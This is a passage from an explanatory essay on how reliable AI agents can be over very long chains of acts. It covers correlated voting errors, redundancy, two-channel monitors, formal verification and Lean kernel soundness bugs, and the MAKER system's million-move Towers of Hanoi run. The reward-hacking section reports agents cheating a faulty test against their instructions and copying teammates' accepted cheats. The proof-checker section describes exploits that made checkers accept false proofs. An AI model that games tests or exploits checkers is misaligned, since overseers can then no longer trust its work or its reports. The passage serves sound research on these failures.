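error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

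Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. (The correlation ρ is between the underlying scores, whereas r is between the errors themselves.)

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. For pairs of openly available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. At that value, if each vote is wrong 20% of the time, the majority's error rate has a floor of about 14%, however many votes are added. Across the range of correlations they measured for such pairs, the floor runs from about 4% to 18%. These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, which nobody has tested for errors as rare as one in 100 million.

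#### Errors that spread between agents

Agents can also start with different errors and acquire the same ones by reading each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, and only code that cheated could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating and allowed agents to report the faulty test instead.

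In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but did not stop the spread, because the rejected code stayed in the shared record and 34% of the agents who saw it cheated anyway. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

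A miss rate measured on isolated agents would have been far too low here. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved a faulty test, so it is unclear how often such cascades happen in ordinary work. They are not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment with a planted cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

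An agent's owner can keep some errors from spreading by having checkers record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, and by removing rejected work from view. These steps don't prevent errors that the checkers already share.

### Making errors less alike

The obvious remedy is to use different designs. The chance that two designs both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between their θ values. If inputs that are hard for one design tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and joint failures are rarer than they would be if the designs failed independently. So it is better to choose methods with different weaknesses than to hope that work by different authors will have them. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers already look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them.

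It is hard to know which differences between language models reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. Some of these joint errors would happen even without correlation, because each model is often wrong. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one that differs more from the model it checks.

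Varying the instructions is easier than varying the model, but it didn't help when Nitarach tested it on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and a vote decided the answer. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the model solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. It solved 40 with each of two unequal mixes of four prompts, which is within the normal variation between runs, and 38 with an equal mix. The mixes included strategies such as working backwards or trying small cases first. The new prompts were no better than the original when used alone, so any benefit from variety had to make up for weaker attempts.

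The scores are evidence that these prompts did not help, but the measured correlations don't explain why. The formula used to measure them gives −1/(N − 1) for every problem with both right and wrong attempts, whatever the data. The negative correlation on each problem therefore doesn't support Nitarach's further argument that there was no correlation left to remove.

#### Different information

Using varied checkers does not help if they all rely on the same wrong information. Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian test referred to a document that none of the models had received, and one concerned a court ruling that probably came after their training. Adding more models without access to those sources could not supply the missing information, but a single model with access might.

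Likewise, a seventh check in the payments program would be useless if it read the corrupted file, but a phone call to the supplier, using a number from an older contract, could expose the error immediately. If such a call catches 99% of the errors that all the other checks miss, it lowers the floor on the error rate by a factor of 100. The owner then has to consider what could make both the file and the old contract wrong.

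#### Physical separation

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider it reasonable to assume that copies of hardware fail independently if they have separate housings and power supplies, are electrically isolated from each other and are shielded well enough from their surroundings. This assumption doesn't apply to design flaws, which every copy shares, or to a disaster large enough to destroy all the copies.

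Assuming that programs fail independently makes a large difference to the calculated risk. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a system runs three different programs once a second and votes on their outputs, and each program fails once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing within an hour. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli can say only that the chance is between zero and about 1%.

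#### Private randomness

Random choices help when they change what a check examines, as the bases do in the Miller-Rabin primality test. If the checkers draw their bases separately and privately, the chance that a checker mistakes a composite number for a prime (θ in the Eckhardt-Lee model) is at most a quarter for every composite number.

Randomness in a language model's answers is much less useful. Li and Hai asked the same models the same questions several times, with some randomness in how each answer was generated. This changed the models' wording more than their judgement. The scores behind repeated votes had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three hardly reduced the expected loss.

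#### Discarding suspect outputs

An agent may be able to tell that an answer is suspect without knowing the right one. The system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, for instance, discards answers that are too long or badly formatted. Disagreement between programs is another warning sign. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's flap controls, which ran two different programs and disconnected if the outputs differed by too much. The controls could disconnect because the aircraft could fly and land safely without them. A system that can stop safely is at risk only when its programs agree on a wrong output, but a system that has to act, such as a program landing an aircraft, also fails when it has no answer.

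Errors on which all the checkers agree are the hardest to recognise. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking about opposite claims, since a model that accepts both "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y" must be wrong about one of them. But a model that consistently gets the comparison backwards will pass this check. They also trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models had accepted. Given a shared error and a correct agreement, it ranked the error more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar types of claim. On new datasets this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

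When checkers disagree, someone can examine their reasons instead of counting votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing model that finds the points where agents' arguments diverge and compares the evidence on each side. The auditor beat majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average. On two sets of mathematics problems, it chose the right answer in 65% and 82% of cases where only a minority of agents had found it.

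These gains are useful but far too small for effective perfection. To perform a million acts, the agent in the first example has to reduce b from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000. None of the remedies tested on language models comes close to that reduction. Private randomness can achieve it where a theorem limits the miss rate, as in testing whether a number is prime. For other acts, the agent would need some way to remove the shared flaw.

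### When redundancy adds risk

Adding checkers can also create new ways to fail. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argued that more guards might make the facilities less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, where a new guard might be an accomplice of the thieves; social shirking, where guards may pay less attention when they expect others to be watching; and overcompensation, where managers who feel safer may take more risks.

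A made-up example shows how the first of these can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a facility has a 10% chance of an outside attack each year, and each guard independently misses half of all attackers. Each guard also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of helping thieves, and can let them in alone. With k guards, the yearly risk is about 0.1 × 0.5^k + 0.001 × k. The risk is lowest with six guards, at about 0.76%. With 12 guards it is 1.2%, higher than with four.

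Bunn agreed in a published reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), that it is wrong to treat guards as technical components that don't affect each other's performance. Bunn thought the problem arose in virtually any system where someone must decide how many people to assign to a critical task. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

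The facility should consider what each guard can do alone before adding more. If it opens its gates only when two guards agree, a thief needs two accomplices. With 12 guards who turn traitor independently, the chance of at least two traitors is about one in 15,000, and the total risk falls to about one in 11,000. Software checkers that run separately and don't know about each other can't shirk, but they can add risk if any of them can change the act it is checking, so a checker that can only approve or reject is safer.

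## Removing faults by proof

Adding checks cannot reduce an agent's error rate below the floor set by a shared fault, but removing the fault can. An agent whose program has no faults makes no design errors, however many acts it performs. Nobody can be certain that a program is free of faults, but this uncertainty does not grow with the number of acts.

Suppose one agent has a constant, independent error rate, e, of one in a million per act. Another agent has a chance f of one in 1,000 of containing a fault, and never errs if it contains none. Their chances of completing n acts without an error are:

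constant error rate: (1 − e)^n

possibly fault-free: at least 1 − f

Over a billion acts, the agent with the constant error rate has about one chance in 10^434 of making no errors. The possibly fault-free agent has at least a 99.9% chance, even over a trillion acts. Over fewer than about 1,000 acts, the constant error rate gives the better guarantee, since a faulty program might fail on its first act.

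The chance that a program contains no faults, 1 − f, is its probability of perfection. Suppose a company runs a million copies of an agent, all the copies run the same program, and the only possible errors are design errors. The company then has a 99.9% chance that no copy will ever err, whereas before it expected about a thousand of them to. But there is a 0.1% chance that every copy has the same fault.

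### A complex channel and a simple one

Most useful programs are too complicated for anyone to believe they have no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how such a program can benefit from being paired with a simpler system. The idea came from the emergency shutdown system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and the safety requirement allowed it to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler. Either system could shut down the reactor on its own.

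Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system had no design faults, but somebody might claim it of the secondary one. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel like this "possibly perfect". A perfect channel, in their sense, never has a critical failure however long it operates. (They leave out hardware breakdowns.) If p is the complex channel's chance of failing on a demand, and f is the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, then:

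chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ p × f

The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel cannot fail, so a system failure requires the complex channel to fail on this demand and the simple channel to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The chance that the complex channel fails can be multiplied by the chance that the simple one is imperfect, because the simple channel either has a fault or doesn't, whichever demand comes next. For known values of p and f, learning that it has a fault doesn't change the chance that the complex channel will fail on this particular demand.

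Multiplying two programs' ordinary failure rates would not give the chance that both fail, because different programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs, as in the Eckhardt-Lee model. Burns and Littlewood note in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that when two programs each fail on one demand in 1,000, the chance that both fail is often far greater than one in a million.

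The argument requires a property that rules out failure on any demand. A valid proof of correctness isn't enough, because the specification it relies on may be wrong, but it is a reason to believe that f is small.

#### Doubts that affect both channels

In practice, someone has to estimate p and f, and both estimates can be wrong for the same reason. If the complex channel fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust the simple channel less as well. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate term, C, the chance of a flaw common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if there is one:

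chance that the system fails on a demand ≤ C + p × f

The suggested values are one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for p and one in 100 for f, so C plus the product of p and f is about 2 in 100,000. If p and f both improved to one in 10,000, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no figure lower than one in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

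Littlewood and Povyakalo proposed another method, which does not assume the estimates are independent. Someone who is 95% confident that p is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that f is too, can be 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below one in 100 million. The two doubts, 5% and 10%, add up to 15%, which is far above any error budget considered so far.

Burns and Littlewood apply the two-channel argument to deadlines. Engineers measure how long the complex channel's tasks take, and calculate the longest the simple channel's tasks could take from its code and a model of the hardware. Burns and Littlewood argue that these methods are different enough for the estimates to be independent too.

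#### Many demands

The product p × f is the chance of failure on a single demand, and failures over many demands all depend on the same fault. Leaving C aside, the chance of any failure in n demands is at most n × p × f, and never more than f. If p is one in 1,000 and f is one in 100, that chance is at most 0.1% over 100 demands and at most 1% over any number. The complex channel therefore helps most when demands are rare, as with an emergency shutdown system. For an agent that performs a billion acts, multiplying by p gives little benefit, and the agent has to rely on the simple channel being perfect.

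For a payments program, the simple channel could be a monitor that blocks any payment that exceeds the balance or goes to an account not on an approved list. A few lines of code can do this, and they may well have no faults even if the program choosing the payments has many. But the monitor enforces only those two rules, so it would let through a payment of twice the right amount to an approved supplier if the balance covered it.

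Choosing what to monitor can be harder than writing the monitor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby report that the aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks, with the "healthiest" one in charge. That computer gave the right commands but could not send them. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The rules for judging a computer's health were wrong, so software that met its requirements could still have left the engines without fuel. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring what matters to the whole aircraft, such as the fuel in each tank.

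### What a proof of a program guarantees

Formal verification provides the strongest evidence for a small f. Engineers write the specification in a mathematical language, define exactly what each instruction of the program does, and prove that every possible run meets the specification.

A program that returns the larger of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test. Proving it correct takes only two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the program returns the first, and otherwise it returns the second. In both cases the result is one of the inputs and is at least as large as the other. The proof covers every pair, including those no tester would think of and those an opponent might choose.

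The specification has to require both properties. If it required only that the result be at least as large as each input, a program that always returned the largest possible 64-bit number would meet it, and the proof would be valid.

Proofs about real programs are much longer, and people make mistakes in long proofs. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write proofs in a formal language and checks them. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Many proof assistants, including Lean, use a small component called the kernel for the final check. The rest of the system can be huge and full of faults, because the kernel should reject any bad step. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has only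 about 400 lines of code.

A long proof checked by a kernel can be almost as trustworthy as a short one. If every step had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed error, a proof of 10 billion steps would contain about 10,000 errors. But a kernel without faults accepts no bad steps, so doubt about the kernel does not add up with each step. A longer proof does use more of the kernel's features, so it has more chances to run into a fault.

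Yudkowsky (2008) applied this point to AI systems that modify themselves. Chip designers use machine-checked proofs because they cannot repair a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it. People are too likely to miss an error in a proof with 10 billion steps, and the theorem-proving programs of the time had too many possible steps to search to find such proofs alone. Engineers therefore chose the intermediate goals, a program filled in the details, and a simple verifier checked the proof. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system that could do all this itself might keep its goals stable through many modifications. The search problem is much less serious now that AI agents write proofs with tens of millions of lines, but the system would still need a correct specification of what must stay the same.

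### The record of verified programs

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, the core of an operating system, met a formal specification. Testing and early use had found 16 defects, and the proof uncovered another 144. The work took about 20 person-years. They assumed that the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions), some assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

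Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the original program requires. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues tested it and other compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs across them. Early versions of CompCert produced some wrong code because of mistakes in a part that the proof did not cover. Another problem arose because CompCert's description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number. Once these faults were fixed, six years of processor time turned up no more wrong code from CompCert, while every other compiler they tested produced some.

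Other verified systems have failed in similar places. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that ran across several computers and found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code. In 2026, the blog post *who watches the watchers* described two bugs found by testing lean-zip, a file-compression library verified in Lean. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, and could be triggered by a specially made 156-byte file. The other was in the library's archive parser, which did not check the size stated in a file before using it.

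This record supports a fairly small f for the verified code. It gives much less reason to trust a complete product that contains such code, since an error in any part counts against the agent.

The effort required used to be the main obstacle to verifying more. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, AI agents wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

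### Errors in the enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

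The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, or about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) reports in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Experts had read the published arguments for decades without correcting these errors, although none of them made the classification false.

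The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: a^n + b^n never equals c^n for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, and the failure would reveal the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds without revealing it.

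Axiom's statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no definition leaves out a group, since an incomplete list would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that no definition lets in too much, because a list with extra groups would still contain every simple group.

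A checked proof may also differ from the written argument it came with. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written one. The formal theorem still holds, but checking it does not validate the written argument. An agent would have the same problem if it verified one version of its program and ran another.

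### Faults in proof checkers

Kernels have faults too, and in 2026 AI systems became good at finding them. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to make Lean's kernel accept any statement, and Lean (2026) announced a repair on 22 July. The attack required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a more worrying example, produced with the help of AI. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's "disproof" passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on part of a definition. Nanoda did make that check, but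 the version Kumar used had an unrelated fault, which its developers had repaired a week earlier. The false proof exploited both faults by placing an invalid expression, which the old nanoda accepted, in the part of the definition that the kernel did not check.

If the two checkers had faced only honest mistakes, they would have been extremely unlikely to both accept the same faulty proof. But multiplying their miss rates does not give the risk of error when someone is searching for a proof that gets past both. Any agent that keeps revising its proof until a checker accepts it is doing this kind of search, even if it does not intend to cheat.

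Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independently rechecking proofs helps much, and knows of no case where it has caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Paulson, who has worked on the proof assistant Isabelle, prefers smaller kernels. Some systems build features such as recursive functions into the kernel, where mistakes can lead to contradictions. Others derive the same features from a few basic axioms, which takes more work but keeps them outside the kernel. Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, though Paulson says they were few.

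Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records another fault, in which the kernel could treat two different expressions as equal because their short numerical fingerprints happened to match. Kernels with independent implementations of the relevant part rejected the bad proof. So a second checker removes many faults, though it failed in the Collatz case.

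Software outside the kernel can also mislead a user. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a fault in how it cut up strings of text.

The checker can itself be verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction. It still assumes that set theory is consistent, and a fault in the compiler or runtime could make con-leche go wrong. To reduce the compiler risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler fault would now have to affect both versions in the same way to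 go unnoticed.

This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a fault in the official kernel would matter only if that proof relied on it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

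### Fetzer's objection

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification rests on confusing an algorithm, which is a logical structure, with a program running on a physical machine, which causes events. People can prove theorems about the algorithm, but no proof can settle what the machine will do, because that is an empirical question. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

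Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that Fetzer had misrepresented the aims of their field. The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful answer in 1989, comparing verification with the rest of applied mathematics. An engineer's calculations for a bridge also concern a model, and they are valuable even though someone must check separately that the steel matches the model. Avra Cohn, who worked on verifying a British microprocessor called VIPER, accepted a version of Fetzer's point. A proof can only relate one description to another, because neither a physical chip nor its designers' intentions are mathematical objects.

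Another response is to extend the model to lower layers of the system. In the late 1980s, researchers at the American company Computational Logic proved a small stack of systems correct together, from a programming language down to the design of a processor. Later work extended the seL4 proof to cover the compiled program. Each extension replaces an assumption about a complicated layer with assumptions about a simpler one beneath it, though the lowest layer is always physical.

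The Meltdown flaw, disclosed in 2018, showed how hardware can undermine what a proof guarantees. It let ordinary programs read protected memory on many Intel processors, through side effects that the usual processor models left out. seL4's developers had to add a workaround for affected machines, although nothing was wrong with their proof.

Fetzer was right that a proof alone cannot make f zero for a physical agent. By the union bound, f is at most the sum of the chances that the specification is wrong, that the checker accepted a bad proof, and that the model misdescribes the machine. Each of these chances enters the sum only once, however long the agent runs, so together they can fit within an error budget over any horizon. Random hardware errors are different because each operation is another chance for the machine to depart from its model, and a proof about the program does not make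 these errors rarer.

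## AI agents on chains of a million steps

Nobody has proved that a large language model follows a specification, so an agent built on one has to make its errors rare by checking its work. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues presented MAKER, a system that used such checks to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks all differ in size and start stacked on one of three pegs. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575, and MAKER got every one right. Leading models that had to write out the whole solution themselves usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed with more.

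### How MAKER works

MAKER calls the model once per move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model outputs the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. A model that writes out all the moves becomes less reliable as the record of its own output in its context grows.

MAKER repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, which is the sequential voting described earlier. Two votes count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match.

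MAKER discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted instead of counting it. In their first tests, the researchers tried to repair bad formatting, as many systems do, but they noticed that badly formatted answers often contained confused reasoning before the formatting error. Their stricter software also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once.

### Votes and cost

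MAKER succeeds only if the vote on every move picks the right answer. If p is the chance that a single answer is wrong and n is the number of moves, then:

chance of no error = (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)^(−n)

This assumes that errors are independent, that every move is equally hard, and that all wrong votes go to the same answer. Solving for the lead gives the smallest k that keeps the chance of any error within the budget d:

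k = ln((1 − d)^(−1/n) − 1) / ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up

For a small budget, the expression inside the upper logarithm is close to d/n, the equal share of the budget that each move gets.

For a 90% chance of success over 1,048,575 moves, the upper logarithm is about −16.1. If single answers are right 99% of the time, the lower logarithm is −4.6 and the ratio is 3.5, so MAKER needs a lead of 4. At 99.9% accuracy, the ratio is 2.3 and a lead of 3 is enough. The table shows how sharply the chance of a flawless run rises with the lead.

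| Lead (k) | Answers right 99% of the time | Answers right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The required lead in votes grows slowly as chains get longer. At 99% accuracy, a chain 100 times longer needs a lead about one vote larger, and at 99.9%, one extra vote is enough for a chain 1,000 times longer. In the legend behind the puzzle, monks are moving 64 disks, which takes about 18 billion billion moves. For a 90% chance of finishing without an error, the formula gives a lead of 11 votes at 99% accuracy, or 7 at 99.9%.

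Each move takes about k/(1 − 2p) votes on average, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to n × ln(n), as shown earlier. The votes on one move can run at the same time, so the running time grows only in proportion to n.

Putting several moves into each call is much less efficient. If each call produces m moves and generating one move costs c, the total cost is about:

c × n × k / ((1 − p)^(m − 1) × (1 − 2p))

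The term (1 − p)^(m − 1) shrinks exponentially as m grows, because the more moves an answer contains, the less likely it is to be right throughout. With an error rate of 1% per move, only about one answer in 23,000 gets all 1,000 moves right, so MAKER would have to discard or outvote nearly everything the model wrote. The table gives the cost for the same 90% chance of success.

| Moves per call | Lead needed | Cost compared with one move per call |
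|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 3 | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 3 | about 17,000 times |

Making ten moves per call would therefore cost little more than making one, if the model's error rate per move stayed the same. The exponential growth also depends on comparing whole answers. If an outside check could find the first wrong move in a long answer, the agent could keep the moves before it and continue from there.

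### Choosing a model

The researchers first measured each model's error rate on a random sample of moves. They could check the answers easily because the strategy determines the right move at every step. Error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. The researchers then compared the projected cost of the whole run. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, made the fewest errors, and GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest price per token. But GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without such reasoning, had by far the lowest projected cost. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, would have been cheaper, but the service that ran it was less dependable, which matters over millions of calls.

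For a 95% chance of success, GPT-4.1 mini needed a lead of 3. By the formula, that lead is enough for any error rate below about one in 270. A more expensive reasoning model would have cost more in total even if it had never made a mistake, because each of the million moves requires at least one answer.

### Errors that voting might not remove

Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake on the same move. To check for this, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. This was encouraging, but the sample was too small to rule out a serious problem. If the model always failed on one in every 10,000 moves, the full puzzle would contain about 100 such moves, but a sample of this size would have a 37% chance of including none of them.

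The full run revealed some shared errors. If errors were independent and all moves equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. They were both wrong on many more when the software accepted long answers, especially if it also repaired their formatting. Discarding such answers reduced the number.

Answers longer than roughly 700 tokens had an error rate of about 10%, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones, so the researchers excluded any answer over 750 tokens. Few answers were that long, so excluding them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was fewer shared errors. In one long answer, the model overlooked that disk 2 lay underneath disk 1. It counted three legal moves, although there should be only one under the strategy, and kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the maximum length of 2,048 tokens.

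Most moves needed only three valid votes, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially with each round. One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds. The right move was to place disk 2 on disk 13, but some answers moved disk 13 onto disk 14. Disk 14 was at the bottom of a stack of 11 disks, and the model had mistaken the bottom for the top. Some of these answers listed disk 13 at one end of the stack and some at the other, so MAKER counted them as different answers, which made it harder for the wrong move to win. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more votes afterwards. But if the model had preferred one wrong answer on just this move, requiring a larger lead would only have made failure more certain.

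### Why the puzzle suited the method

The researchers gave the model the strategy. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the model had to move disk 1 one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that left disk 1 where it was. Each step therefore had one right answer, which the model could work out from the previous move and the current position alone.

The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the whole puzzle. They wanted to test whether language models could carry out a known plan over a very long chain of steps. Finding a plan is a different ability, and voting by counting identical answers is poorly suited to it because good plans can differ in wording and steps.

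In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let agents divide a problem into parts themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split up a multiplication, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the parts. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This goes further than following a supplied strategy, but multiplication still has a single right answer and a known way to break it down. The researchers leave open whether some important tasks have no such breakdown, or none that is practical to find.

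### Ordinary long tasks

Most agents on long tasks work without a vote after every step, and their errors tend to persist. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on tasks of up to 32 steps, in 10,664 runs. In the most realistic task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. If every step had the same independent chance of error, the success rate over 16 steps would be the square of the rate over 8. The table compares that prediction with the results for the three models that did best at 8 steps.

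| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps, predicted | 16 steps, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 45% | 0% |

The percentages are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 runs. Even so, the drop for Qwen2.5-72B is far too large to be due to chance. The other six models succeeded at most 20% of the time at 8 steps, and two of them did slightly better at 16, so their results are weak evidence about the shape of the decline. Across Mittal's longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after a first error.

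*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found a similar pattern in 23,392 runs by ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. Reliability fell more than in proportion to a task's complexity, which depended on the kind of work as well as its length. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the weighted share of subtasks that agents completed fell from 90% to 44% in software engineering, but only from 74% to 71% in document processing.

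On long tasks, giving agents a memory of earlier events did not help any of Khanal and colleagues' ten models and hurt some of them. In Mittal's experiments, showing agents only recent turns and a summary of the current state made success decline faster. MAKER's prompts contain even less history, yet its error rate stayed steady, probably because a puzzle position contains everything needed for the next move and a vote has already confirmed it. Mittal's agents, by contrast, lost some of their own earlier reasoning and had to rely on a state that nobody had checked.

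These were weak models by the standards of late 2026. Mittal's commercial models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all small and from 2025 or earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a person would take. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Stronger models can therefore go much further before they fail, but they still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement.

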